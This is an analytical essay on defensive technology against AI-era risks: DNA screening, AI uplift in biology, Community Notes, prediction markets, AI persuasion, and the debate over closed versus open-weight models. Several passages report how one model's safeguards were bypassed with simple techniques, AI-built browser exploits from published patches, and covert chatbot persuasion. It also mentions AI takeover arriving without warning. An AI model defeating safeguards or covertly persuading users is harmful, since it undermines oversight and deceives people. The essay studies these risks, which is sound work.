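Unlike most d/acc projects, Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work, has a numerical target with a date. Its staff members Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that they want over 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied to the suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would be stopped 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9).

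At that rate, a buyer who makes five independent attempts has about an 81% chance of getting at least one order through. Ellis makes the same argument about hackers who simply retry. In biology, however, a failed attempt can have consequences. If the first supplier to stop an order reports it, and the police act on the report before the buyer succeeds elsewhere, 72% of such buyers are caught first. The November policy requires screening tools to report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, which may matter more than a few extra points of accuracy. The reports should also give outsiders something to count. Nobody can currently say how many attacks screening has prevented, and it may be none, because very few people have tried.

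Monrad and colleagues write that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because there are new ways of assembling genomes from short fragments. They add that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless someone patches them, and link to SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. As far as they can tell, no one in the world works full-time on securing benchtop machines. They write for a funder whose main program is screening, but say they would give it a lower priority if new technology weakened it enough.

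### How much AI helps a beginner

Critics argue that AI is making biological attacks easier while these defenses advance slowly. Controlled studies support the critics on computer tasks but, so far, mostly not on laboratory work.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners who could use language models with beginners who had only the ordinary internet, on biology problems that people solve at a computer. After adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without the models and over 17% with them, a little over a threefold increase. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The largest gap was in a coding task, where scores averaged 78% with AI and 17% without. One set of long written answers showed no benefit, with scores of 53% with AI and 58% without.

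*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 beginners in a real laboratory, the largest and longest of its kind. Participants attempted a series of tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without. These percentages represent only four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. AI did seem to help with one step, growing cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without, and the AI group needed less time and fewer attempts. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

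The YouTube rating may help explain why the two studies differ. Much laboratory skill is manual or visual, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or noticing that cells look unhealthy, and video teaches this better than text does. The trial's result is consistent with the physical bottleneck that Buterin counts on. But the participants were beginners using models from mid-2025, which are now well over a year old, and Esvelt also worries about lone attackers who already have the skills. People can also hire others to do the hands-on work, which is one reason Sentinel Bio is starting a program on contract research firms and automated laboratories. If machines take over more of the bench work, the trial's result will be less reassuring.

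### Who installs the protection

Attack and defense in biology are both slow, so the dispute is about which side's delays last longer. Buterin has a good argument about durability. An air filter catches AI-designed viruses about as well as natural ones, and it needs no warning, diagnosis or cooperation from the people breathing the air. A building that has one stays protected as long as someone keeps changing the filter. AI may also speed up the defenses that do require research. PopVax, which designed its vaccine with its own protein-design software, is a fair example. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026) argues that this possibility deserves at least as much discussion as the threat.

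Critics can accept all of that and still ask who will install the equipment. Sewage monitoring expanded because Congress paid for it during an emergency, and DNA screening is about to expand because the government can withhold grants. Clean air has no budget or penalty behind it. Even with emergency money, the sewage network took about three years to cover 45% of Americans, and it needed fewer than 2,000 sites, whereas the United States has millions of buildings. Even if a clean-air effort began in January 2027 and moved as fast, it would reach 45% around the start of 2030, later than some critics expect the danger to arrive. Starting with hospitals, schools and airports would be better, but nobody has funded that either.

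Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate. Those protections would be useful even without an attack, which is also the strongest practical argument for clean air.

Two annual measurements would do a lot to settle the dispute. One is the share of schools and hospitals whose rooms get at least five air changes an hour, and the other is a repeat of the laboratory trial with the newest models and enough participants to detect a doubling in the share who finish. If the share of clean rooms stayed flat while the share of AI-assisted beginners who finish rose from 5% to 40%, Buterin would have to accept that passive protection is falling behind AI. Critics would have to concede if most of those rooms met the standard by 2030, a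 randomized trial showed that people in them caught fewer infections, and beginners using the best available AI still mostly failed.

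## Information: Community Notes and prediction markets against AI persuasion

Unlike air filters, which protect people whether or not they notice them, corrections protect only the people who see and believe them. In January 2025, Buterin praised two information defenses, saying that Community Notes continued to do well and that prediction markets had had a breakout year. Researchers have since published the kind of figures he left out. They have also measured how well AI persuades people, which is a large part of what these defenses are supposed to protect against.

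### How X decides which notes to show

Volunteers for X's Community Notes write notes on posts they consider misleading and rate each other's notes. X uses a "bridging" algorithm, which favors notes that people with different views find helpful. If X showed the most popular notes, whichever political camp had more volunteers would decide what counts as misleading. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm as a form of matrix factorization, which explains a large table of ratings with a few hidden quantities.

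The algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, and raters are not asked about their politics. It then calculates two numbers from each note's ratings. The slant measures how much approval depends on the rater's viewpoint, and the helpfulness score measures the approval that remains after accounting for slant. X shows a note only if its helpfulness score is high enough.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes, and 90 of the raters lean left.

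| | Approval on the left (90 raters) | Approval on the right (10 raters) | Overall approval | Score without the slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 10% | 91% | 55% |
| Note B | 80% | 70% | 79% | 75% |

A majority vote would favor note A. In this simplified version of the algorithm, the score is the midpoint between the two camps' ratings, so note B scores higher. With a threshold of 70%, X would show only note B. The real system places raters on a continuous scale. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's Community Notes team, reports that the system also needs about ten ratings before it shows a note.

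X publishes the code and ratings for Community Notes, so outsiders can check the results. This suits d/acc well, since nobody has to trust an editor. But the system works worst on false claims that one camp badly wants to believe, because the camps won't agree on a correction. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) describes another weakness. Volunteers earn the right to write notes partly by rating in line with the final verdict, which gives them a reason to guess what others will say.

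Contributors also keep rating a note after it appears, and X removes the note if its score falls too far. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 437,396 notes written up to July 2024. X had displayed 10.0% of them, but 30.2% of the displayed notes later disappeared, so about 7% of all the notes were displayed and stayed up.

### A good correction that arrives late

The notes that do appear work well. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) compared posts that received notes between October 2022 and June 2024 with similar posts whose notes never appeared. Showing a note cut later reposts by 61.2% and raised the odds that the author would delete the post by 94.3%. Slaughter and colleagues used a different method on posts from spring 2023 and found a 46.1% cut in reposts. The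 notes also seem to be accurate, at least on one subject. Miller and colleagues cite a study that judged 97% of the Covid vaccine notes it examined entirely accurate.

Most reposts happen before a note appears, though. In Chuai's data, a typical note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, while posts collected half of their reposts in 6.25 hours. If the reposts still to come halve every 6.25 hours, about 80% of all reposts remain after two hours, but only 13% after 18.1 hours. A note that cuts the remaining reposts by 61.2% would therefore prevent about 49% of all reposts if it appeared at two hours, and 8% at 18.1 hours. This rough model comes close to the paper's own estimates, which were 52.3% for a note shown at two hours and a median of 10.1% in practice (the average was 14.9%). Slaughter and colleagues estimated that notes cut reposts by 11.6% overall and views by only 5.5%.

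Those averages cover only posts that received a note. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the ratings company NewsGuard found no notes on 93.1% of the false election claims it checked shortly before the November 2026 midterms. Some of the uncorrected claims came from Elon Musk, who owns X. If the other 6.9% lost 14.9% of their reposts, Community Notes prevented about 1% of the reposts of false election claims. This rough estimate mixes data from different years. It would be too low if the most popular falsehoods are more likely to get notes, but it could be too high because Chuai and colleagues found that notes work less well on political posts and on posts from influential accounts.

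Community Notes don't seem to change the behavior of the users they correct. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no overall change in what users posted after a correction. The quarter of accounts with the worst records went on to post 8.3% more misleading content. If notes don't deter misleading posts, they have to address each one individually.

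So Buterin's claim was right about individual notes, which were doing well in January 2025. It was too generous about the system.

### AI writes the notes and people still have to rate them

In September 2025 X began letting AI programs propose notes, though human raters still decide which ones appear. By September 2026 it was showing 86% more notes a day, from human and AI writers combined. X's own program, the Community Writer, runs on the company's Grok models and wrote 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. It also wrote the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where it competed with another writer.

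Community Notes is one of the better examples of AI strengthening a defense, but a shortage of ratings has become its next bottleneck. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that volunteers and AI programs submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous half-year, while ratings per note fell by 35%. The total number of ratings therefore grew by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03). More than half of the notes still waiting for a verdict in June had fewer than the ten ratings they need.

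The Community Writer is designed to work despite this shortage of ratings. It predicts which posts are worth a note and deletes its own notes when early ratings look bad. Its notes use only 22% of all ratings but make up over half of the notes shown. Other AI writers have been less successful. In a field test reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), X accepted 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of human notes. The accepted AI notes also took longer, with a median of 7.4 hours compared with 5.9 for human notes. Li and Bakker attribute part of the difference to a late start that left the AI's notes with fewer ratings.

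Community Notes has become less decentralized, because the company that owns the platform now writes most of the corrections people see there. X has released the program's code, and outsiders can run competing writers, but Miller and colleagues counted only 19 active writer accounts, several of them run by X itself. Raters can reject a bad note, but if Grok has a blind spot and no one else writes the missing note, they have nothing to rate.

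### Copies on other platforms

Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted versions of Community Notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, reports Meta's figures of 1.4 million contributors, over 50,000 published notes, and 200 million Americans who saw a note in July 2026. Meta is now testing the system in 16 Latin American countries. Mündges notes that Meta has published about one note for every 28 contributors, and that people may stop writing notes if hardly any of theirs appear.

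Coverage on Meta's platforms looks as thin as on X. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. In the midterms, the first nationwide American vote since Meta dropped its professional fact-checkers, notes did reach politicians' posts, though some of the notes checked no facts (Mantzarlis, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, 2026).

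In the United States, Meta adopted Community Notes but dropped professional fact-checking, a loss that a count of adoptions would miss. This loss may also hurt the notes, because volunteers often rely on fact-checkers' work. Miller and colleagues cite research showing that notes on already documented falsehoods are twice as likely to link to fact-checkers.

In 2023, Buterin hoped to see notes across the whole internet. *Community Notes Across Platforms* tested a step toward this by searching Bluesky, a rival network, for claims that already had a note on X. Some of the matching posts appeared after the note was ready, so Bluesky could have corrected them at once. Reusing notes is an attractive way around the shortage because it needs no new raters.

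### Prediction markets after the breakout year

The claim about prediction markets holds up well on trading volume. On Polymarket alone, traders staked nearly $3.7 billion on the 2024 presidential race, according to *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025). Its American rival Kalshi has since grown very large. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) counts 64.7 million trades there, covering about 16.8 billion contracts that each pay $1 if an event happens.

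The markets were also accurate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that every market-based forecast of the 2024 national race beat every poll-based model. Kalshi beat the poll-based models in the state and Senate races as well. But on control of the House, someone who trusted the polling site FiveThirtyEight and bet against Kalshi's price would have made 32 cents per dollar. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts did even worse, because they ran for only six days and few people traded in them.

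One election is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Researchers usually score a forecast by squaring its error, so lower scores are better. A market that gave the winner 60% scores 0.16, and a model that gave 50% scores 0.25. Had the other candidate won, the market would have scored 0.36, worse than the model's 0.25. Hundreds of daily forecasts of one race are all scored against the same result. The 2026 midterms allow another test, since polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If market prices also underestimated Democrats in those races, traders were mostly repeating the polls.

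To work as defenses, prediction markets must also withstand manipulation. When a manipulator pushes a price away from the truth, better-informed traders can easily profit by betting against the manipulator, which protects large markets much more than small ones. This doesn't protect the process of deciding which bets won. On Polymarket, holders of a token called UMA vote on disputed outcomes. The paper *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a March 2025 case in which one large holder used that vote to hijack the result of a bet. Polymarket called the attack unprecedented. A few months later, its users revolted over a dispute about whether Volodymyr Zelensky's outfit counted as a suit.

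Insider trading is harder to judge. An official who bets on a secret decision makes the price more accurate, which helps everyone who reads it, but also takes money from honest traders and gains a private interest in the decision. Polymarket lets people trade under pseudonyms, which makes such officials hard to identify. Researchers now take the problem seriously, and *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket's prices, cites separate 2026 papers on insider risk and on manipulation by very large traders.

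None of these figures shows whether people who believed a false rumor checked the price and changed their minds, the outcome Buterin's category requires.

### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a demanding test of AI persuasion. In three of the paper's four experiments, about 4,000 people in total rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The human persuaders had money at stake, and the debaters among them chose the issues and prepared in advance.

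| Who argued against the AI | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence over the control group, about three times as much as professional canvassers, who raised them by under 7 pence.

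The AI won mainly on volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and 12 with them. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people rarely noticed which were which. The effect of the limits suggests that capping the length and speed of messages would be a simple defense, but somebody would have to impose the cap on the persuader.

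The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders showed a lasting effect on donations.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Participants in these experiments agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that agreement. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some users, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on one economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by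 21 points. These figures are shares of people on a yes-or-no question, so they aren't comparable with Hackenburg's 0-to-100 scale. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an open argument.

Campaigns have run into the same obstacle. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that 1.7% of the voters one midterm campaign texted replied to its chatbot. The essay also argues that if AI persuasion worked, Republicans, who bought about 90% of the AI-generated ads, should have beaten their polls, but they did worse. That inference is weak because many things affect an election, and ads with AI-generated pictures don't test whether conversations with AI persuade voters. The reply rate is much better evidence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic,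 yet*, cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, versus $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is modest compared with the steep fall in the cost of a break-in.

A small persuasive effect can be more dangerous than a large one if it reaches more people. If a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 1,700 reply. Even if conversations shifted that group by 21 points, about 360 people would change their minds. If a chatbot that 100,000 people already use every day shifts them by 1 point, about 1,000 change their minds. The result is therefore reassuring about campaigns, but less so about the few companies whose chatbots have hundreds of millions of users.

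Velez and colleagues studied one policy question and did not test scams, emotional dependence, or advice that a user asks for and acts on. AI safety researchers worry most about a small number of officials and engineers who consult AI all day. The difficulty of getting people's attention doesn't protect this group, because they are already listening to AI.

### Private conversations

Neither of Buterin's two defenses covers these conversations. A Community Note needs a public post and about ten raters, but a private chat has only one reader. Prediction markets need questions with checkable answers, but Hackenburg's participants mostly argued about what the government ought to do. A user could check a factual claim against a market price, but only after beginning to doubt the claim. Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had built a remedy for chatbot-induced delusions applies here too.

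Some protections work inside the conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. A later correction reversed the increase, and instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intends to persuade them makes it less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labeling messages as AI-written has not had this effect, so a useful disclosure has to reveal the intent to persuade.

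Most of these measures depend on whoever runs the chatbot, who may be the one doing the persuading. The exception is teaching people what to expect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a brief lesson helps. Such lessons don't require any company's permission, so they fit d/acc more closely than anything else tested so far, though they would have to reach a billion users.

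### Two studies worth repeating

The best measurements of Community Notes stop in June 2024, before AI began to write notes. X publishes enough data to repeat Chuai's analysis on posts from 2026, including false posts that never received a note. If notes now prevented at least a third of all reposts of false political claims, critics would have to accept that AI had made this defense much stronger. If they still prevented only a few percent, despite an 86% rise in the number shown, Buterin should stop listing Community Notes as a success against deliberate falsehood.

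The eight-week experiment is the persuasion study to repeat, using the strongest current models and subjects on which people ask for advice, such as money, health and whom to trust. An effect that stayed near 1 point would be strong evidence against the critics' fear that AI can quietly steer its users. If it reached 5 or 10 points, attackers could persuade people who never agreed to an argument, in conversations where Community Notes volunteers cannot attach a note.

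## Whether open access to AI helps defenders or attackers

Nearly every defense that uses AI depends on who has the strongest models and when. Mozilla fixed flaws in Firefox with a model that most people couldn't use, and whoever runs a chatbot largely controls how it tries to persuade. People who agree about how fast developers fix flaws can therefore still disagree about whether a few trusted companies should keep the best models to themselves or let anyone download them. Scott Alexander and Vitalik Buterin argued about this in public in late 2026.

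### Alexander's case for a lead

*Against SURA* (Alexander, 31 October 2026) divides the plans for surviving superintelligence into two groups. Plan A, which Alexander prefers, is a worldwide pause on AI development, hopefully lasting decades, to give researchers time to work out how to make AI trustworthy. Plan C is for a world that fails to agree on a pause, where companies keep racing.

In Plan C, the companies that take the danger seriously, which Alexander calls "alignment-pilled", get as far ahead of the others as they can. When AI is on the brink of superintelligence, they agree to stop together and "burn the lead", which means using it for safety research. A six-month lead gives them six months for this work. They wait until the brink because the most advanced AIs would help most with the research, and they release their AI just before a less careful rival overtakes them. Alexander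 calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if nobody can get a global pause in time. It could protect people everywhere, because everyone has a stake in whether a careful or a careless company builds the first superintelligence.

Alexander uses "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA) as the name for a position he opposes, and *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition. Under SURA, a company that fears its own technology must stop even if its rivals carry on, its worried employees should quit even if they work on safety, and a worried country should restrict AI even if other countries won't. Alexander thinks this gives up the chance of a good Plan C while adding little or nothing to the chance of Plan A. If a careful company is four months ahead of a careless one and stops for good, the careless one takes the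 lead four months later.

The blogger Nicholas Decker makes the economic version of the argument. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, writes that companies can reduce the danger by monitoring their models more closely during training or by delaying when something looks risky, but that both are expensive. A company needs a lead, and some market power, to afford them. (An AI start-up, Mechanize, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.)

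Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of a good outcome depends on Plan C. He thinks this is Alexander's strongest point. But he expects reasonable versions of SURA to improve Plan C's chances too. He also thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) describes a company that stops its frontier training, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes if other companies don't follow. In a two-month trial, the company would lose at most two months of its lead, much less than in Alexander's version. Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise a conditional pause than simply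 to pause. A conditional promise commits them to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing, which companies seldom do.

### Buterin's answer

Vitalik Buterin replied on 28 November with *Contra Scott on SURA*, arguing that Plan C looks wrong whatever one expects from AI. If AI turns out to be "only" as important as the industrial revolution, he thinks everyone should share it, and a small group in one country shouldn't decide who gets access. If AI could destroy the world within three years, he finds it hard to see why people who believe that are building it at full speed.

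Buterin takes his moral argument from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s, which praised "asymmetric weapons" that work better for people who are in the right. Logical debate is asymmetric because, at its best, it can only prove true things. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for good and bad people. Buterin regards Plan C as a symmetric weapon because any group can decide that it is the good one and race to get ahead. He concludes that Plan C and a nationalistic post by an American technology entrepreneur differ greatly in tone but amount to basically the same thing.

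His practical objection, as reported in EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), is that if several companies adopt Plan C, each may start to treat the others' faster development or weaker safeguards as a threat. Suppose two careful companies are level with each other and six months ahead of everyone else. If each trusts the other to stop, both get six months for safety work. If neither does, each expects that stopping would give the other a six-month lead, so both keep going and spend none of their lead over everyone else on safety.

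Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in October in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon a little behind. Companies may have stronger private models, but judging by the public ones, no company was far enough ahead to carry out Plan C alone. Two or three would have to stop together, and how long they could stop would depend on which of their competitors counted as careful.

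Buterin also objects that a race of this kind would reward secrecy and leave the important choices to technology executives, their policy advisers and government officials, according to EconoTimes. The plan also relies on the careful companies to align a superintelligence, keep control of it under pressure, and then share the gains. He notes that the leading companies' proposals for sharing them mostly concern their own countries' citizens, and that people elsewhere would have no enforceable claim.

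He proposes instead to spread defensive AI tools so widely that no organization has a decisive advantage. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, among several countries so that no single organization held the complete set. This resembles his 2025 proposal for chips that need signatures from three international bodies. Splitting the weights guards well against one company seizing power, but much less against a model that has goals nobody intended, because the people holding the pieces could all be honest and still agree to run it.

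Pace (2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander accepts that careful companies may fail to agree on a pause, but he doesn't think the next step should be to press the better side to surrender. He says he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army just because war is evil. Pace thinks this comparison leaves out the danger that the better side creates. He imagines drug cartels planning to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia of well-meaning citizens planning to overthrow it first and then restore democracy. A government that stopped the cartels would still arrest the militia.

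Which comparison fits depends on how much safer the careful company is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if the careful company builds superintelligence first, 60% if a careless one does, and 5% if governments agree to a global pause. If the careful company quits in protest and this leads to a pause with probability p, the risk becomes 0.05p + 0.6(1 − p). That is below 30% only if p is above about 55%, which is a lot to expect from one company's protest. But if the careless company is almost as safe, with a 35% chance of catastrophe, p only needs to be above about 17%. People who think all the companies use much the same unreliable methods will therefore tend to side with Pace, as Demski's point about shared training methods would suggest.

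### Mythos and the case for letting defenders go first

The case for restricting a model is easier to test when the danger is hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on software by itself. Instead of releasing it to the public, Anthropic gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, says these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. It calls this a head start, a period when selected defenders can use a capability that attackers don't yet have.

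People who never had access to Mythos also benefited, since anyone who updated Firefox got the fixes for the flaws it found there. An organization that runs its own unusual software gets much less from the arrangement, because nobody on Anthropic's list is likely to examine that software.

Bruce Schneier was skeptical, noting in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026), published in May, that Britain's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, comparable to Mythos. A company called Aisle had also reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Schneier suspected that Anthropic was presenting as caution a limit on access that it needed anyway, because Mythos was very expensive to run, and that a reputation for having a dangerously powerful model could help its valuation. If he is right, limiting access gave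 defenders a head start of weeks at best.

Aisle's result is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, because a flaw is easier to find once somebody has announced that it exists. Mythos also stood out more at building attacks than at finding bugs, and it was far better at building them than Anthropic's previous model. The comparison with GPT-5.5 weakens Anthropic's case more, but OpenAI added safeguards to hinder criminals, so the model's release didn't give attackers everything it gave defenders.

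Attackers now have access to a model comparable to Mythos with few safeguards. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported on 17 August that the Chinese company Zhipu had launched GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, summarizes Anthropic's tests of it. In one test, the models had to build a complete attack from a known bug in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 4%, Mythos 6%, and Zhipu's previous model none. In another test, GLM-5.3 worked over a day with less than an hour of supervision from a researcher. It found several unknown bugs in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files.

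Zhipu gave the model some safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues got around them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. Those techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had a reason to look for faults, but a US government testing center had independently judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own machine, estimates that removing the safeguards altogether costs about $1,200.

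Open access also helps defenders, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Zhipu reports, according to SC Media, that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including some about 40 years old. A hospital that Anthropic never invited can run the model on its own software without sending its code to another company or worrying that someone will withdraw access. This is the kind of defense d/acc was meant to encourage, but it is unclear whether many hospitals have the staff to do it.

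Two months after the launch, a series of serious vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. He cites reports that emergency security teams were strained, which he takes as a sign that the system was working. The disclosures don't show that open-weight models made security worse, since defenders using any good model would also uncover a wave of flaws.

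The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December are the better example for people who favor restriction, because the companies couldn't have kept their methods secret if everyone had had the same models. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *AI #197* that AI will keep gaining abilities nobody anticipated, and that some could have terrifying consequences if closed American models didn't have a large lead.

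### What a head start is worth

A head start for defenders protects people only if the defense reaches them before the head start ends. If the defense takes time L to deploy and the head start lasts H, people are exposed for L − H, or not at all if H is larger.

Two published estimates suggest how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch's index of hacking ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures general ability. The best open-weight model on 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

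These figures probably overstate the head start. Raschka puts the gap at 64 days when Kimi's weights came out. It grew to 93 only because 29 more days passed without a better open-weight model. Attackers already had Kimi during those 29 days, so the days do not count toward the head start. The cyber estimate seems too long for the same reason. Mantell and Stewart describe it as the gap in October, and counting back six or seven months gives March or April, close to the announcement of Mythos. GLM-5.3 arrived in August, which makes the head start about four months.

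For L, the table uses 55 days, which is Verizon's figure for how long it takes to fix half of the flaws under attack, and 12 months, which is how long the hypothetical hospital group needs to install a security system. The last row assumes, as the earlier patching table does, that the number of unfixed flaws halves every 55 days.

| | H = 6.5 months (cyber, October) | H = 4 months (Mythos to GLM-5.3) | H = 3 months (general, December) | H = 64 days (general, at release) |
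|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed period if L = 55 days | None | None | None | None |
| Exposed period if L = 12 months | 5.5 months | 8 months | 9 months | About 10 months |
| Machines still unfixed when the head start ends, at the 55-day pace | 8% | 21% | 31% | 45% |

The deployment lag ends when most users have the defense, and the last row shows how many still lack it. With a 64-day head start, nearly half of the machines are still vulnerable when attackers get the model, even though every head start looks long enough in the first row.

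The calculation also omits the time defenders need to confirm a flaw and write the patch. If that takes two months, the quicker organizations need about 116 days in all after getting the model. That leaves them exposed for about three weeks if the head start is 93 days, and for over seven weeks if it is 64. The backlog of unchecked bugs that Mythos found suggests that two months may be optimistic.

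A head start on a particular flaw can end early if the developer publishes the fix before users receive it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that were public in Firefox's code but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the browser has over 200 million users. Although this was a controlled test, it shows that publishing a fix before shipping it gives attackers a starting point. Developers can narrow this gap themselves by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them.

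In the formula, cutting the deployment lag by a month has the same effect as adding a month to the head start, but the shorter lag lasts longer. A company that restricts its newest model adds a few months to the head start, and the next model has to be restricted again. A hospital group that learns to install updates in three months instead of 12 keeps that advantage against every later model, including those of foreign governments that would ignore any restriction. This favors Buterin's emphasis on defensive capacity. However, the hospital group needs years to become that fast, and a few months of restriction are useful until then.

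The gap also limits Plan C, since careful companies can pause only until the nearest careless one catches up. If that company is an open-weight developer, the pause could last two or three months by Raschka's measure, or perhaps longer if the leaders have better models they haven't released. Buterin has reasons to welcome open-weight releases that narrow the gap, but each one shortens the time Alexander's plan would leave for safety work.

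### Why biology may be different

Alexander is neutral on whether open-weight models should be banned. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he grants that an open-weight model is the only kind of AI a user can truly own, and that such models may determine whether people end up as free citizens or dependents of a few companies. He also notes that people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it and become leading developers themselves without huge amounts of computing power.

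He would wait because he thinks governments react to disasters much more readily than they prepare for them. If criminals use open-weight models to hack people, the damage may reach billions of dollars, and governments will then act. He makes an exception for AI takeover, because a clever AI would give no warning before it was ready to take over.

Alexander finds biological attacks scarier than hacking but expects a warning there too. Most bioterrorists have been very incompetent, and the median attack by a group or individual on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. He argues that AI would make such attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, so he expects an attack with a few victims to alarm governments into banning the models.

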